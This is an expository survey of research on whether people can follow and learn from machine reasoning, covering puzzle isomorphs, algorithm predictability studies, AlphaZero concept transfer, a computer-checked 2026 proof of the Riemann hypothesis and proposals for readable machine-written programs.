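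In the Move version, three monsters of different sizes pass three globes of different sizes to one another. A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger, and a monster may not receive a globe smaller than one it already holds. The monsters correspond to the pegs, and the largest globe to the smallest disk.

In the Change version, each monster keeps its own globe, but the globes can grow and shrink. If two globes are the same size, only the one held by the larger monster may change. A globe may not change to the size of a globe that a larger monster holds. Now the monsters correspond to the disks and the three possible globe sizes to the pegs. The same illegal move looks like this in each version:

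| Version | Position | Illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Tower | The smallest disk is on the left peg and the middle disk on the centre peg | Move the middle disk to the left peg |
| Move | The small monster holds the large globe and the medium monster the medium globe | Pass the medium globe to the small monster |
| Change | The large monster holds a small globe and the medium monster a medium globe | Shrink the medium monster's globe to small |

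Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon compared such isomorphs in *Why are some problems hard?* (1985). People took up to 16 times as long to solve the hardest version as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs. Earlier experiments had found that Change problems took about twice as long as Move problems. The size of the puzzle and the length of the shortest solution are the same in every version, so neither can explain these differences.

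*Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) traces the puzzle's difficulty to memory. When people judged whether single moves were legal, they compared two globes faster if the same monster held both than if different monsters held them, presumably because in the second case they had to remember one globe's size. The Change version is even harder because players must imagine a globe at its new size before comparing it with a real one.

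These delays on single moves were much too small to add up to a 16-fold difference. Their main effect was to keep people from planning. People spent most of their time on slow moves that left them, on average, as far from the goal as when they started. Then they finished in about a minute, moving quickly and making almost no mistakes, and this last stage looked almost the same in every version. They now paused before each pair of moves, which suggests that they were planning two at a time. They apparently couldn't think two moves ahead until they had practised the rules enough to apply them without effort.

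Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer simulation of this process with a working memory of about five items. At first, the two main rules take up three and four items in the Move version, and four and five in the Change version. With practice, each rule shrinks to a single item. Until then, the five-item rule in the Change version can fill the whole memory, leaving no room for the globes or a plan.

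The simulation shows only that a small memory could produce the pattern, because the researchers chose the limit of five and set other values from experiments on the same puzzles. The psychologist John Anderson instead explained the two stages by the relative effort different search strategies require. The 16-fold difference also depends on working conditions. Differences between easy and hard versions were much smaller in later experiments in which people manipulated pictures on a computer instead of using pencil and paper while thinking aloud.

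All of these rules fit in a few lines, so even a short description can require more memory to follow than a reader has. The difficulty was also largely temporary. A reader who finds an account of a network impossible to follow may manage it a few days later, once its basic steps have become familiar.

### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can follow given their limits on memory and calculation. A program falls outside the window if it relies on so many stored rules or cases that a person could only look them up, or if it stores almost nothing but calculates so deeply that nobody can keep track.

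The chess endgame of king and pawn against king shows both edges. White wants to promote the pawn to a queen, and Black wants to stop it. One program could store the result of every position in a table, which would give perfect answers but no reasons for them. If we treat mirror images as the same, the pawn can stand on 24 squares. Each king can stand on 64, and either side may be about to move, so the table would have 24 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 196,608 entries, including some impossible positions.

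Another program could store only the rules of chess and try every continuation. If each player has about six legal moves at each turn, ten moves by each side give 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, sequences. This program would also be perfect, and its code may fit on a page, but nobody could follow its reasoning on a particular position.

Chess players use rules that lie between the two. If White's king is too far away to help, they can count moves. With the pawn on b5, Black's king on f5 and White to move, the pawn needs three moves to reach b8 and Black's king needs four, so the pawn promotes safely. If it is Black's turn, the king arrives in time to capture the new queen. When both kings are near the pawn, players need a few more rules. For example, if the pawn is on e4 with Black's king in front of it, White wins by getting the white king to d6, e6 or f6.

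A dozen or so such rules cover most of what a player needs, and she can remember and apply them. But what a player can follow depends on her skill. A beginner who has to work out what "d6" means may find even the counting rule hard, while a master may see at a glance that the pawn will promote.

### Predicting what an algorithm will do

People can predict some programs that lie far outside the window. Nobody can follow the calculations a large language model makes when it decides whether a post is about politics, yet most people could guess its answer. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

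- It is available if the idea behind it comes easily to mind. People looking at a social media feed soon think of likes, but few think of commas.
- It is compact if a person can treat its behaviour as a single idea. Likes, views and reposts can merge into "engagement", but a mixture of engagement, political balance and the limits of a database server cannot.
- It is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. Sorting by date meets this condition. Sorting by humour may not, because people disagree about what is funny.

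All three depend on the reader. For example, a doctor may recognize a single idea in a group of symptoms that a patient sees as unrelated complaints.

To test the theory, Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 people in the United States, about 50 for each of 25 ways of ranking posts. Each participant saw political posts from the top and bottom of one ranking, with no description of how it worked. They then practised predicting, with feedback, which of two new posts would rank higher. Finally, they made predictions without feedback, where random guessing would be right half the time.

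The researchers included at least two algorithms for every combination of conditions. The table gives an example of each combination, with a typical participant's chance of answering correctly. This chance is derived from the researchers' statistical model and applies across all the algorithms of that kind, not just the example.

| Conditions met | Example of a ranking | Chance of a correct answer |
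|---|---|---|
| None | How caring the post is, plus its share of commas | 48% |
| Available | A formula of likes, reposts and views, with random noise | 49% |
| Compact | Number of first-person pronouns, with random noise | 53% |
| Aligned | A formula of pronouns, word length and punctuation | 58% |
| Available and compact | Likes, with random noise | 58% |
| Available and aligned | A formula of likes, reposts and views | 53% |
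| Compact and aligned | Number of first-person pronouns | 58% |
| All three | Likes, or writing quality as rated by GPT-4o | 89% |

In the raw results, participants were right 85% of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it did not. The two groups did not overlap, since participants were right 79.6% of the time on the least predictable algorithm that met all three conditions and 61.6% on the most predictable of the others.

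The complexity of the ranking method made little difference to whether participants could predict its results. They could predict rankings by writing quality, which came from a very large language model, but not rankings by first-person pronouns, which a person could reproduce by counting. Simulatability would suggest the opposite result.

The pronoun ranking was hard only because nobody told the participants about it, which would have taken one sentence. Availability, as the experiment measured it, is therefore about how hard a rule is to discover from examples rather than how hard it is to understand. Researchers who study unlabelled networks face the same difficulty of discovery.

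The theory is also partly true by definition, since anyone who finds the right idea and applies it just as the algorithm does must predict correctly. How often people found the idea is more informative. When all three conditions held, 61% of participants described a rule that matched the real one closely or completely, compared with less than 1% otherwise. Those with a complete match predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly.

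Some participants did well with the wrong rule. Two in the pronoun group had nearly perfect scores because they ranked posts 15, 16 or 17 days old lower, which happened to work for the posts in the study. Posts with more likes also had more replies and reposts, so a participant could be wrong about which of these mattered and never find out. Like the explanation that a classifier recognises basketballs by their seams, these rules would fail in cases where features that usually occur together do not.

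Other participants protected a failing rule by adding to it. More than 50 described starting with a simple idea, such as the date, and adding more features when they got practice answers wrong. They rarely stated how the features combined, which made their theories hard to refute and nearly useless for prediction. Participants also clung to familiar ideas. Among those whose ranking had nothing to do with likes, views or other engagement, 44% believed that it did.

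The study used only political posts, and the pairs that people compared were far apart in the ranking, which made the task easier. It also tested only one kind of understanding, the ability to predict GPT-4o's judgments of a post's prose. People can do this without knowing how the model produces those judgments, and Popowski and colleagues accept that detecting errors may require knowledge of the model's internals.

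### Clear models and missed mistakes

Knowing a model's internals doesn't always help people detect errors either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model to estimate New York apartment prices. The models used either two features or eight. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the price. The models made the same predictions, so any difference in what people did had to come from the presentation.

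People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they were no more likely to follow that output when doing so would have helped them. On unusual apartments, where the model was badly wrong, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes than people who could not.

The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded people. If a model adds $300,000 for every bathroom, a reader can easily check that it has added $900,000 for an apartment with three. But while checking the sum, she may not ask why a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms, or whether the third is worth as much as the first.

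The participants were ordinary people with a small task and little at stake, and a professional valuer might have used the same display better. Still, the results show that researchers cannot assume that people who predict a model's output well will also catch its errors. Lipton's pneumonia model was similar because its rule about asthma was easy to apply but dangerous to follow.

### Choosing between equally good answers

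When several answers are equally good, a machine could pick the one that people find easiest to read. Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Unpacking Interpretability* using packing problems, in which a computer must fit as much as possible into bins of limited size.

For example, suppose there are two bins, with room for 10 and 7, and five items of sizes 6, 4, 3, 3 and 1. Both of these solutions fill the bins completely:

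| | Bin of size 10 | Bin of size 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 6, 4 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Solution B | 6, 3, 1 | 4, 3 |

People get Solution A if they start with the largest bin and keep adding the largest item that fits. This is a greedy rule, which means taking the best-looking step each time without planning ahead. To get Solution B, they have to save the 4 for the second bin, and the solution doesn't show why.

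The problems in the study had four to six bins and seven to nine items. Participants practised on seven problems, then saw pairs of optimal solutions side by side and chose which was easier to understand. The researchers had refined their measures on an earlier group of 73 people, then registered their hypotheses before testing a new group. Of the 87 people who finished the second study, they kept 73, who made 1,668 usable choices.

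People preferred solutions that were closer to the greedy one, had simpler bins, and displayed the bins and items in order of size. A bin counted as simpler mainly if it held few items and was almost full or almost empty. An increase of one standard deviation in a solution's distance from the greedy one lowered the odds of someone choosing it by 27%. The same increase in the complexity of its bins lowered the odds by 21%, and in the disorder of its display by 31%.

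These effects on probability are modest, between about six and nine percentage points. The three properties together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in choices. People may also have responded to properties that nobody measured, or they may have different tastes. Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the remaining variation, since 64 of the 73 people gave consistent answers when the researchers checked whether anyone preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A.

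The display had the strongest effect, and a computer can improve the display by sorting the rows and columns without changing the solution. The greedy rule concerns which item goes in which bin, which stays the same however someone draws the picture. Its effect remained after a check for whether people just liked patterns that ran neatly down the diagonal. So both the display and the content of a solution affect how readable it seems, even in a problem this small.

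This finding is tentative because the study measured preference. Participants didn't have to repair, extend or find a mistake in a solution, and they may have picked the tidier picture without understanding it any better. The supporting measurements were also weak. Larger differences from the greedy rule made decisions about 4% faster per standard deviation, but the other two properties had no reliable effect on speed. None of the three affected which solution people looked at longer, although the study tracked eye movements with webcams, which are imprecise.

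Pegler and colleagues suggest that software should use such properties to break ties between equally good solutions. It is unclear how much quality people would give up for a more readable solution when there is no tie.

### Do people learn from what a machine learned?

A more demanding test is whether people get better at a task after reading what a machine learned about it. Michie proposed this test in 1988, when he distinguished three grades of machine learning. Weak machine learning requires that a machine's performance improve with data. Strong machine learning also requires the machine to express what it learned in symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong machine learning requires that people who read what the machine learned perform better than people who learned from examples alone.

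Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the test as a difference between two averages:

E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h

One group of people briefly studies the machine's explanation, and τ_ex is its average score on new cases. A similar group studies only examples, and τ_h is its average score. If the groups score 70% and 60%, the explanation's effect, τ_ex − τ_h, is ten percentage points. A negative effect means people would have done better without the explanation. A positive effect counts only if chance alone is unlikely to produce one that large.

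The comparison with unaided learners matters because people improve with practice anyway. The test also doesn't measure whether people like an explanation or believe they understood it. But an explanation can pass without being faithful, since a good tip can improve someone's play even if the machine works differently.

Ai and colleagues list three early successes, all of which used inductive logic programming, a method that learns rules as logical statements. A 2018 study gave people the learned rules directly, in a task about relations between things, and was the first to show an ultra-strong effect. In 2021, people learned a winning strategy for a simple game from explanations in words and pictures. A 2023 study helped people rediscover merge sort, an efficient way to put a list in order. But explanations could also do harm if following them took more effort than solving the problem without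 help.

In the last two studies, experts wrote templates to turn the logical rules into explanations, and every new subject would need new templates. Ai and colleagues tried to automate this step with language models. The task was to find one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the gates that could be faulty into two equal groups. With eight such gates, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54 bits on average.

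A logic program learned this strategy from examples. Some language models then described the program's parts in plain English, and two others combined the descriptions into explanations. Those two and another model that had written none of the explanations graded the results. The graders preferred these explanations to the experts' templates from the earlier studies. People checked the best candidates for errors before using them and found that several with high grades ignored the structure of the circuit.

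Of the 144 people in the trial, 40 learned alone, 62 read the machine-written explanations, and 42 read short ones written by experts. Everyone then chose tests in circuits, in blocked water pipes and in an ordered list of numbers, all of which reward the same strategy. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt. In the circuit task, those with expert explanations did much better than those who learned alone, while those with machine-written explanations did not. The expert explanations were brief and focused on the main rule, while the machine-written ones were longer and more elaborate. The graders had instructions to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, so they may have rewarded the qualities that made the explanations hard to use.

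This account is plausible, but it rests on a small subgroup that the researchers examined after the main analysis found nothing. Across all participants, the experts' explanations didn't produce a significant benefit either. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest effect of the machine-written explanations. The language models included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, and newer models may well write better lessons. A high grade from a language model is poor evidence that people will learn anything, and this result seems the most likely to last.

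### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In all these experiments, somebody already understood the right answer. It is harder to test whether people can learn from a machine when no person already knows the answer. Chess suits this test because programs play much better than people and thousands of recorded games show how experts think.

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

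The researchers began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale for chess players, so the disagreements probably involved something AlphaZero had learned late in training. In each position, AlphaZero's tree search selects one line of play and rejects others. They looked for a direction in the network's activations that could account for this choice.

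A concept vector is a list of weights for the network's activations. Suppose there were only two activations, and their values were 3 and 1 in a position on the preferred line and 1 and 2 at the same point on a rejected line. The vector (1, 0) gives the preferred position a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1, so it fits. In the real search, the preferred line had to score at least as high as several rejected lines at every step. Among the vectors that fit, the search selected the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to give most activations a weight of zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the comparison.

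This produced many candidates, and two filters removed most of them. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. This student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept's positions should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

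The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games and on games between grandmasters, then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Fewer than 1.8% of candidates passed both filters.

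However, the novelty filter compares games rather than ideas. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or may reject it as too risky for a person to play. Passing the filter therefore makes it more likely, but not certain, that a concept is new to people.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first tried to find the best move in about four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

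| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

One concept shows what the players had to learn. In the first of two puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. That trade looks terrible by the usual piece values (nine points for six), and without the pawn's advance it would have lost the game.

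In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the plan useful but "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but they warn that this description may not capture it and say it isn't clear what the two puzzles have in common for AlphaZero. So the grandmaster may have learned to find more of the moves without being able to explain the idea behind them, much as masters already use judgement they can't explain.

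The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept because the sample is so small. They report that the average gain is statistically significant, but a cruder check gives weaker evidence. Scores rose on eight of the ten concepts where they changed, and a result of eight or more would occur about 5% of the time if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall. Five of the 11 extra correct answers also came from the first grandmaster, who started from zero.

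The experiment had no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so even a larger sample would not supply the τ_h that Michie's test requires. The players may have improved because the first round taught them to expect strange moves, rather than because they learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely for champions, who look for surprising moves all the time. To separate the two explanations, someone could show other strong players equally surprising lines that illustrate unrelated concepts, and then give them the same final puzzles.

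If the gains are real, they are evidence against the view that whatever a superhuman program knows must be alien to people. Some of its concepts would belong to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's middle category, concepts that people lack at first but can learn. The experiment can't show how large that category is, because the researchers discarded nearly all the candidate concepts before any person saw them. It also tested only a few of the world's best chess players, and a club player might learn nothing from the same puzzles.

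## Case reports: mathematical proofs found by AI and what people understand of them

Chess players can rarely prove that one of AlphaZero's moves is the best, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. People can therefore be certain that a result is true before anyone understands why, as they were with the most famous proof of 2026.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements together with their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. For example, this line states that 83 times 97 is 8,051 and proves it:

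```
theorem factors : 83 * 97 = 8051 := rfl
```

The statement comes before ":=", and "rfl" means that both sides work out to the same thing, which the kernel confirms by calculating. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, no matter how anyone found the proof. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this assumes that the kernel works correctly and that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Running several independently written kernels makes the first assumption very likely to hold. To check the second, people have to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof.

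A proof can pass such a check without making the reason for the result clear. The first n odd numbers always add up to n². This is true for n = 1, and if it is true for n, adding the next odd number gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it is true for n + 1 as well. A reader can confirm the algebra and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. A picture answers the question:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
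3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

There is one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Each odd number adds an L-shaped layer that turns one square into the next.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. It matters because the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The standard estimate of the number of primes below one million is 78,628, which is 130 more than the actual number, 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes below x is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π) for every x above 2,657. At one million, that limit is about 550.

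On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which concerns primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article on a Chinese news site, that this is seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that only one file had any comments.

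The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is correct, that the files compile and prove exactly this statement, and that several kernels accept the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein describes his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorems depend on 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results, and an independent kernel found no errors in them. That kernel checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes when Sutherland ran it for *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

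Two days after the certification, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Specialists could nevertheless describe the outline almost immediately. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

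- The first step puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. The limit grows only slightly faster than √x.
- The second step shows that a zero with a real part above ½ would break this limit. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would add a wave to the sums whose height grows like x^0.6. Even if the wave were a billion times smaller than x^0.6, it would catch up with √x by x = 10⁹⁰.
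- The third step uses the fact that the zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of ½. If there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. Almost all the difficulty is in the first, which needs chains of about √x "theta lifts" and tools from several other parts of number theory. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. In terms of the test Merry and colleagues proposed for models, people can annotate how the steps combine but cannot yet annotate the first step.

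### Is the shorter proof easier to read?

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof automatically. Jay reports that they could remove at most about 8% by deleting code the final theorems never used, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest consisted of tools for that argument, many of them from established theories that Mathlib lacked.

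On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a complete rewrite in two editions. Both prove the same five theorems as the original, and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition.

| Edition | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 17 million | 175,187 |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 801 |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 792 |

Deleting unused code barely shortened the proof, while rewriting it removed more than 99% of the lines. Most of the original length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof rather than from what the theorem required. To that extent, the original was hard to read for the same reason as the list of picks in number scrabble.

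But the compact edition may be shorter without being easier to understand. Sernau's team gave its readable edition four times as many lines of code, extensive documentation and a navigation guide, so they evidently didn't think the shortest proof was the clearest. Fortnow had made a similar point about the smallest possible circuits in his exchange with Williams. A set of 801 files with a guide is surely easier to follow than 175,187 files with almost no comments, but nobody has tested what readers learn from either edition.

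Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, based on Alpöge's statement that a prose version of the original ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called that number a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because a line of code written to be compact probably takes more prose to explain than a line of the original.

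### What the written accounts explain

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof the day after its release and extended the guide to 265 pages a day later. He produced it with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide covers only the original hypothesis, which it derives from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It also works through the simplest case of the construction in full. It reduces the bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so it doesn't prove the bound itself.

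McBurnett lists two more accounts from the following days, a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, which Claude drafted under his direction. Adriazola says which steps he still takes on trust. None of the written accounts on McBurnett's list explains the whole argument. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians went to number theorist Jack Thorne's talk on the proof in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

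AI systems drafted much of this material, and they may not be good at choosing what to explain. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, as calling their record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because they tend to dwell on trivial points and hurry past interesting ones. Alpöge found an extreme example in Claude's long prose version, where the first theorem began by noting that a number other than ½ must be greater or less than ½. The machine-written explanations that Ai and colleagues tested on people were longer than the experts' explanations and seemed to help less.

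A written proof can also differ from the one that the computer checked. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two don't correspond. The Lean proof can then be correct without showing whether the written argument works. Torres points out that Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing only a Lean proof, but the problem returns as soon as someone writes a guide to it. Naskręcki's atlas partly addresses this by linking each step to the matching Lean code.

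### Proofs that people wrote first

People had an explanation of the classification of finite simple groups before a computer checked the proof. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the rotations of a polygon. The finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are products of primes, and the classification lists them all. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised the human proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days.

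A proof of that length is legible to a community more than to any one reader. Specialists wrote its parts and could explain them, but hardly anyone could hold all of it in mind. The agents' work exposed errors in the published arguments, though most were minor. Formalising the proof made the theorem more certain but didn't by itself give anyone a better explanation of why the list of groups is what it is.

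A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its publication, several people using AI models had reported problems. McBurnett writes that about ninety people and their coding agents then formalised it in Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis.

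### What mathematicians say is missing

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

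The proxy used to work because a person who proved a hard theorem usually had to develop ideas that others could learn and reuse. Tao (2026) gave the Navier–Stokes problem as an example on Mastodon, a few days before OpenAI announced its result. Engineers and weather forecasters know from experience how far they can rely on the equations, so a proof would change little for them. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the advances that work on it could lead to. Tao warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem for that purpose, because people would have the answer without the ideas.

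Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* that universities give credit for original "motivated explanations", much as they have for proofs of open problems. This would reward understanding directly, although judging an explanation's quality is harder than checking a proof.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. The organisers' reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are also public, and nobody may submit more than five. A video is weak evidence of understanding, because the author can rehearse an AI-written script and doesn't have to answer questions, but it does make a named person publicly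 responsible for an explanation.

### Can understanding come later?

Many mathematicians expect people to come to understand these proofs. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) tells students that understanding is the goal, yet welcomed Alpöge's proof in *Initial Thoughts on RH* and looks forward to mathematicians coming to understand it together. Alpöge expects massive simplifications. First proofs are often clumsy, and Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, describes a later stage in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", which he considers the most valuable part of the process.

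Proofs that rely heavily on AI also vary widely in readability. On the day Alpöge released his proof, he and his collaborators published two others, on whether fluid flow can "blow up" by reaching infinite speed. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked all three by how well people had digested them. The proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was already readable. The Navier–Stokes proof still needed to be written up properly, but its strategy was broadly clear. It constructs an approximate solution numerically and then proves that an exact one lies nearby, much as squaring 1.414 and 1.415 shows that √2 lies between them. Tao ranked the Riemann proof last and expected it to take some time to digest.

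One example is enough to show that a proof can be correct without people understanding it, but we can't use these cases to estimate how often that happens. People write about the most famous and most extreme results, and nobody has counted how many AI proofs remain unexplained. The Riemann proof was only 11 days old when Thorne gave his talk, so the lack of a full explanation by then is almost no evidence about whether one will come.

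McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom extended the method to whole families of number systems, assuming that three published theorems hold. Because AI systems can now do much of the work themselves, extending a method is no longer as good a sign that someone understands it as it was when people did all the work.

An older case suggests that the gap can last. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries share one. A simpler proof published in 1997 still needed a computer to check 633 configurations. Mathematicians understood the strategy and could trust the result, but the reason it held was still spread over hundreds of cases.

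The physicist Mario Krenn, who uses AI to design experiments, worries that physics will end up with solutions that physicists cannot understand. An experiment can confirm that a device works without anyone knowing why it works, just as a kernel can confirm a proof that no one understands. But Krenn also thinks that tools could break such solutions into manageable parts. This is plausible where the parts interact weakly, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems. The Riemann proof divides into 14 components, but so much of the difficulty is in the first step that the division won't help much until someone can break that step down too.

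## Proposals for making machine reasoning readable, and trials of them

Sernau's team made the Riemann proof easier to read by rewriting it. Other researchers want machine reasoning that people can read without a rewrite. They put the readable form in the model itself, in an interface between the model and its reader, in the reader's vocabulary, or in the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers.

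### Models that are programs

*Towards Transparent Machine Learning* (Juliano, 2019) proposed a learning system that produces source code instead of weights. The system would search through programs until it found one that fit the training data. An engineer of ordinary skill could then read, correct and test that program like any other.

However, source code can be as opaque as a table of weights. Juliano expected the first results to contain functions with names like `_EB29F654701535CC`, each taking a string of unnamed numbers. He called this the labelling problem. Solving it requires meaningful names, familiar algorithms, and comments that explain what each part of the program is for. Juliano thought that writing such comments might require general AI.

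He also argued that searching for the most accurate program may lead away from readable ones, so legibility has to guide the search from the start. Because the readable program might be slow, he proposed keeping a clear version for people and a fast version for machines, with a proof that the two are equivalent. The readable and compact editions of the Riemann proof are similarly related, since both prove the same theorems.

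Juliano offered no implementation, but parts of his plan have since been carried out. Language models routinely write commented code with sensible names, and MIPS has turned some small trained networks into short programs. A readable program doesn't make the language model that wrote it any more readable, but people can discard the model if the program can do the whole job. For a job like holding a conversation, nobody has a readable program that does as well as a neural network. Juliano's approach would fail if every program good enough for such a job turned out to be millions of lines of unexplained conditions.

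The 2021 blog post *Progressing on Open-Ended Interpretability through Programming Language and User Interface Design* argues that if people can't work out what a machine-written program does, the fault may lie with the language and the programming environment. Its author once had a job finding bugs in old military code, which was mostly readable because the people who wrote it had to understand it too. Languages like C++ and Python don't enforce readability, and most valid programs in them are gibberish. The author therefore proposes that designers develop languages for machines to write and people to read, and improve them by trial and error.

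This diagnosis fits some cases, such as the networks that multiply modulo a prime, which looked messy until someone chose a better transform. But it can't be right about all programs, because the counting argument applies to every language. The post proposes no particular language, so there is nothing to test yet. A fair trial would give people the same machine-made programs in a new language and in Python, and compare how quickly and accurately people answered questions about the programs.

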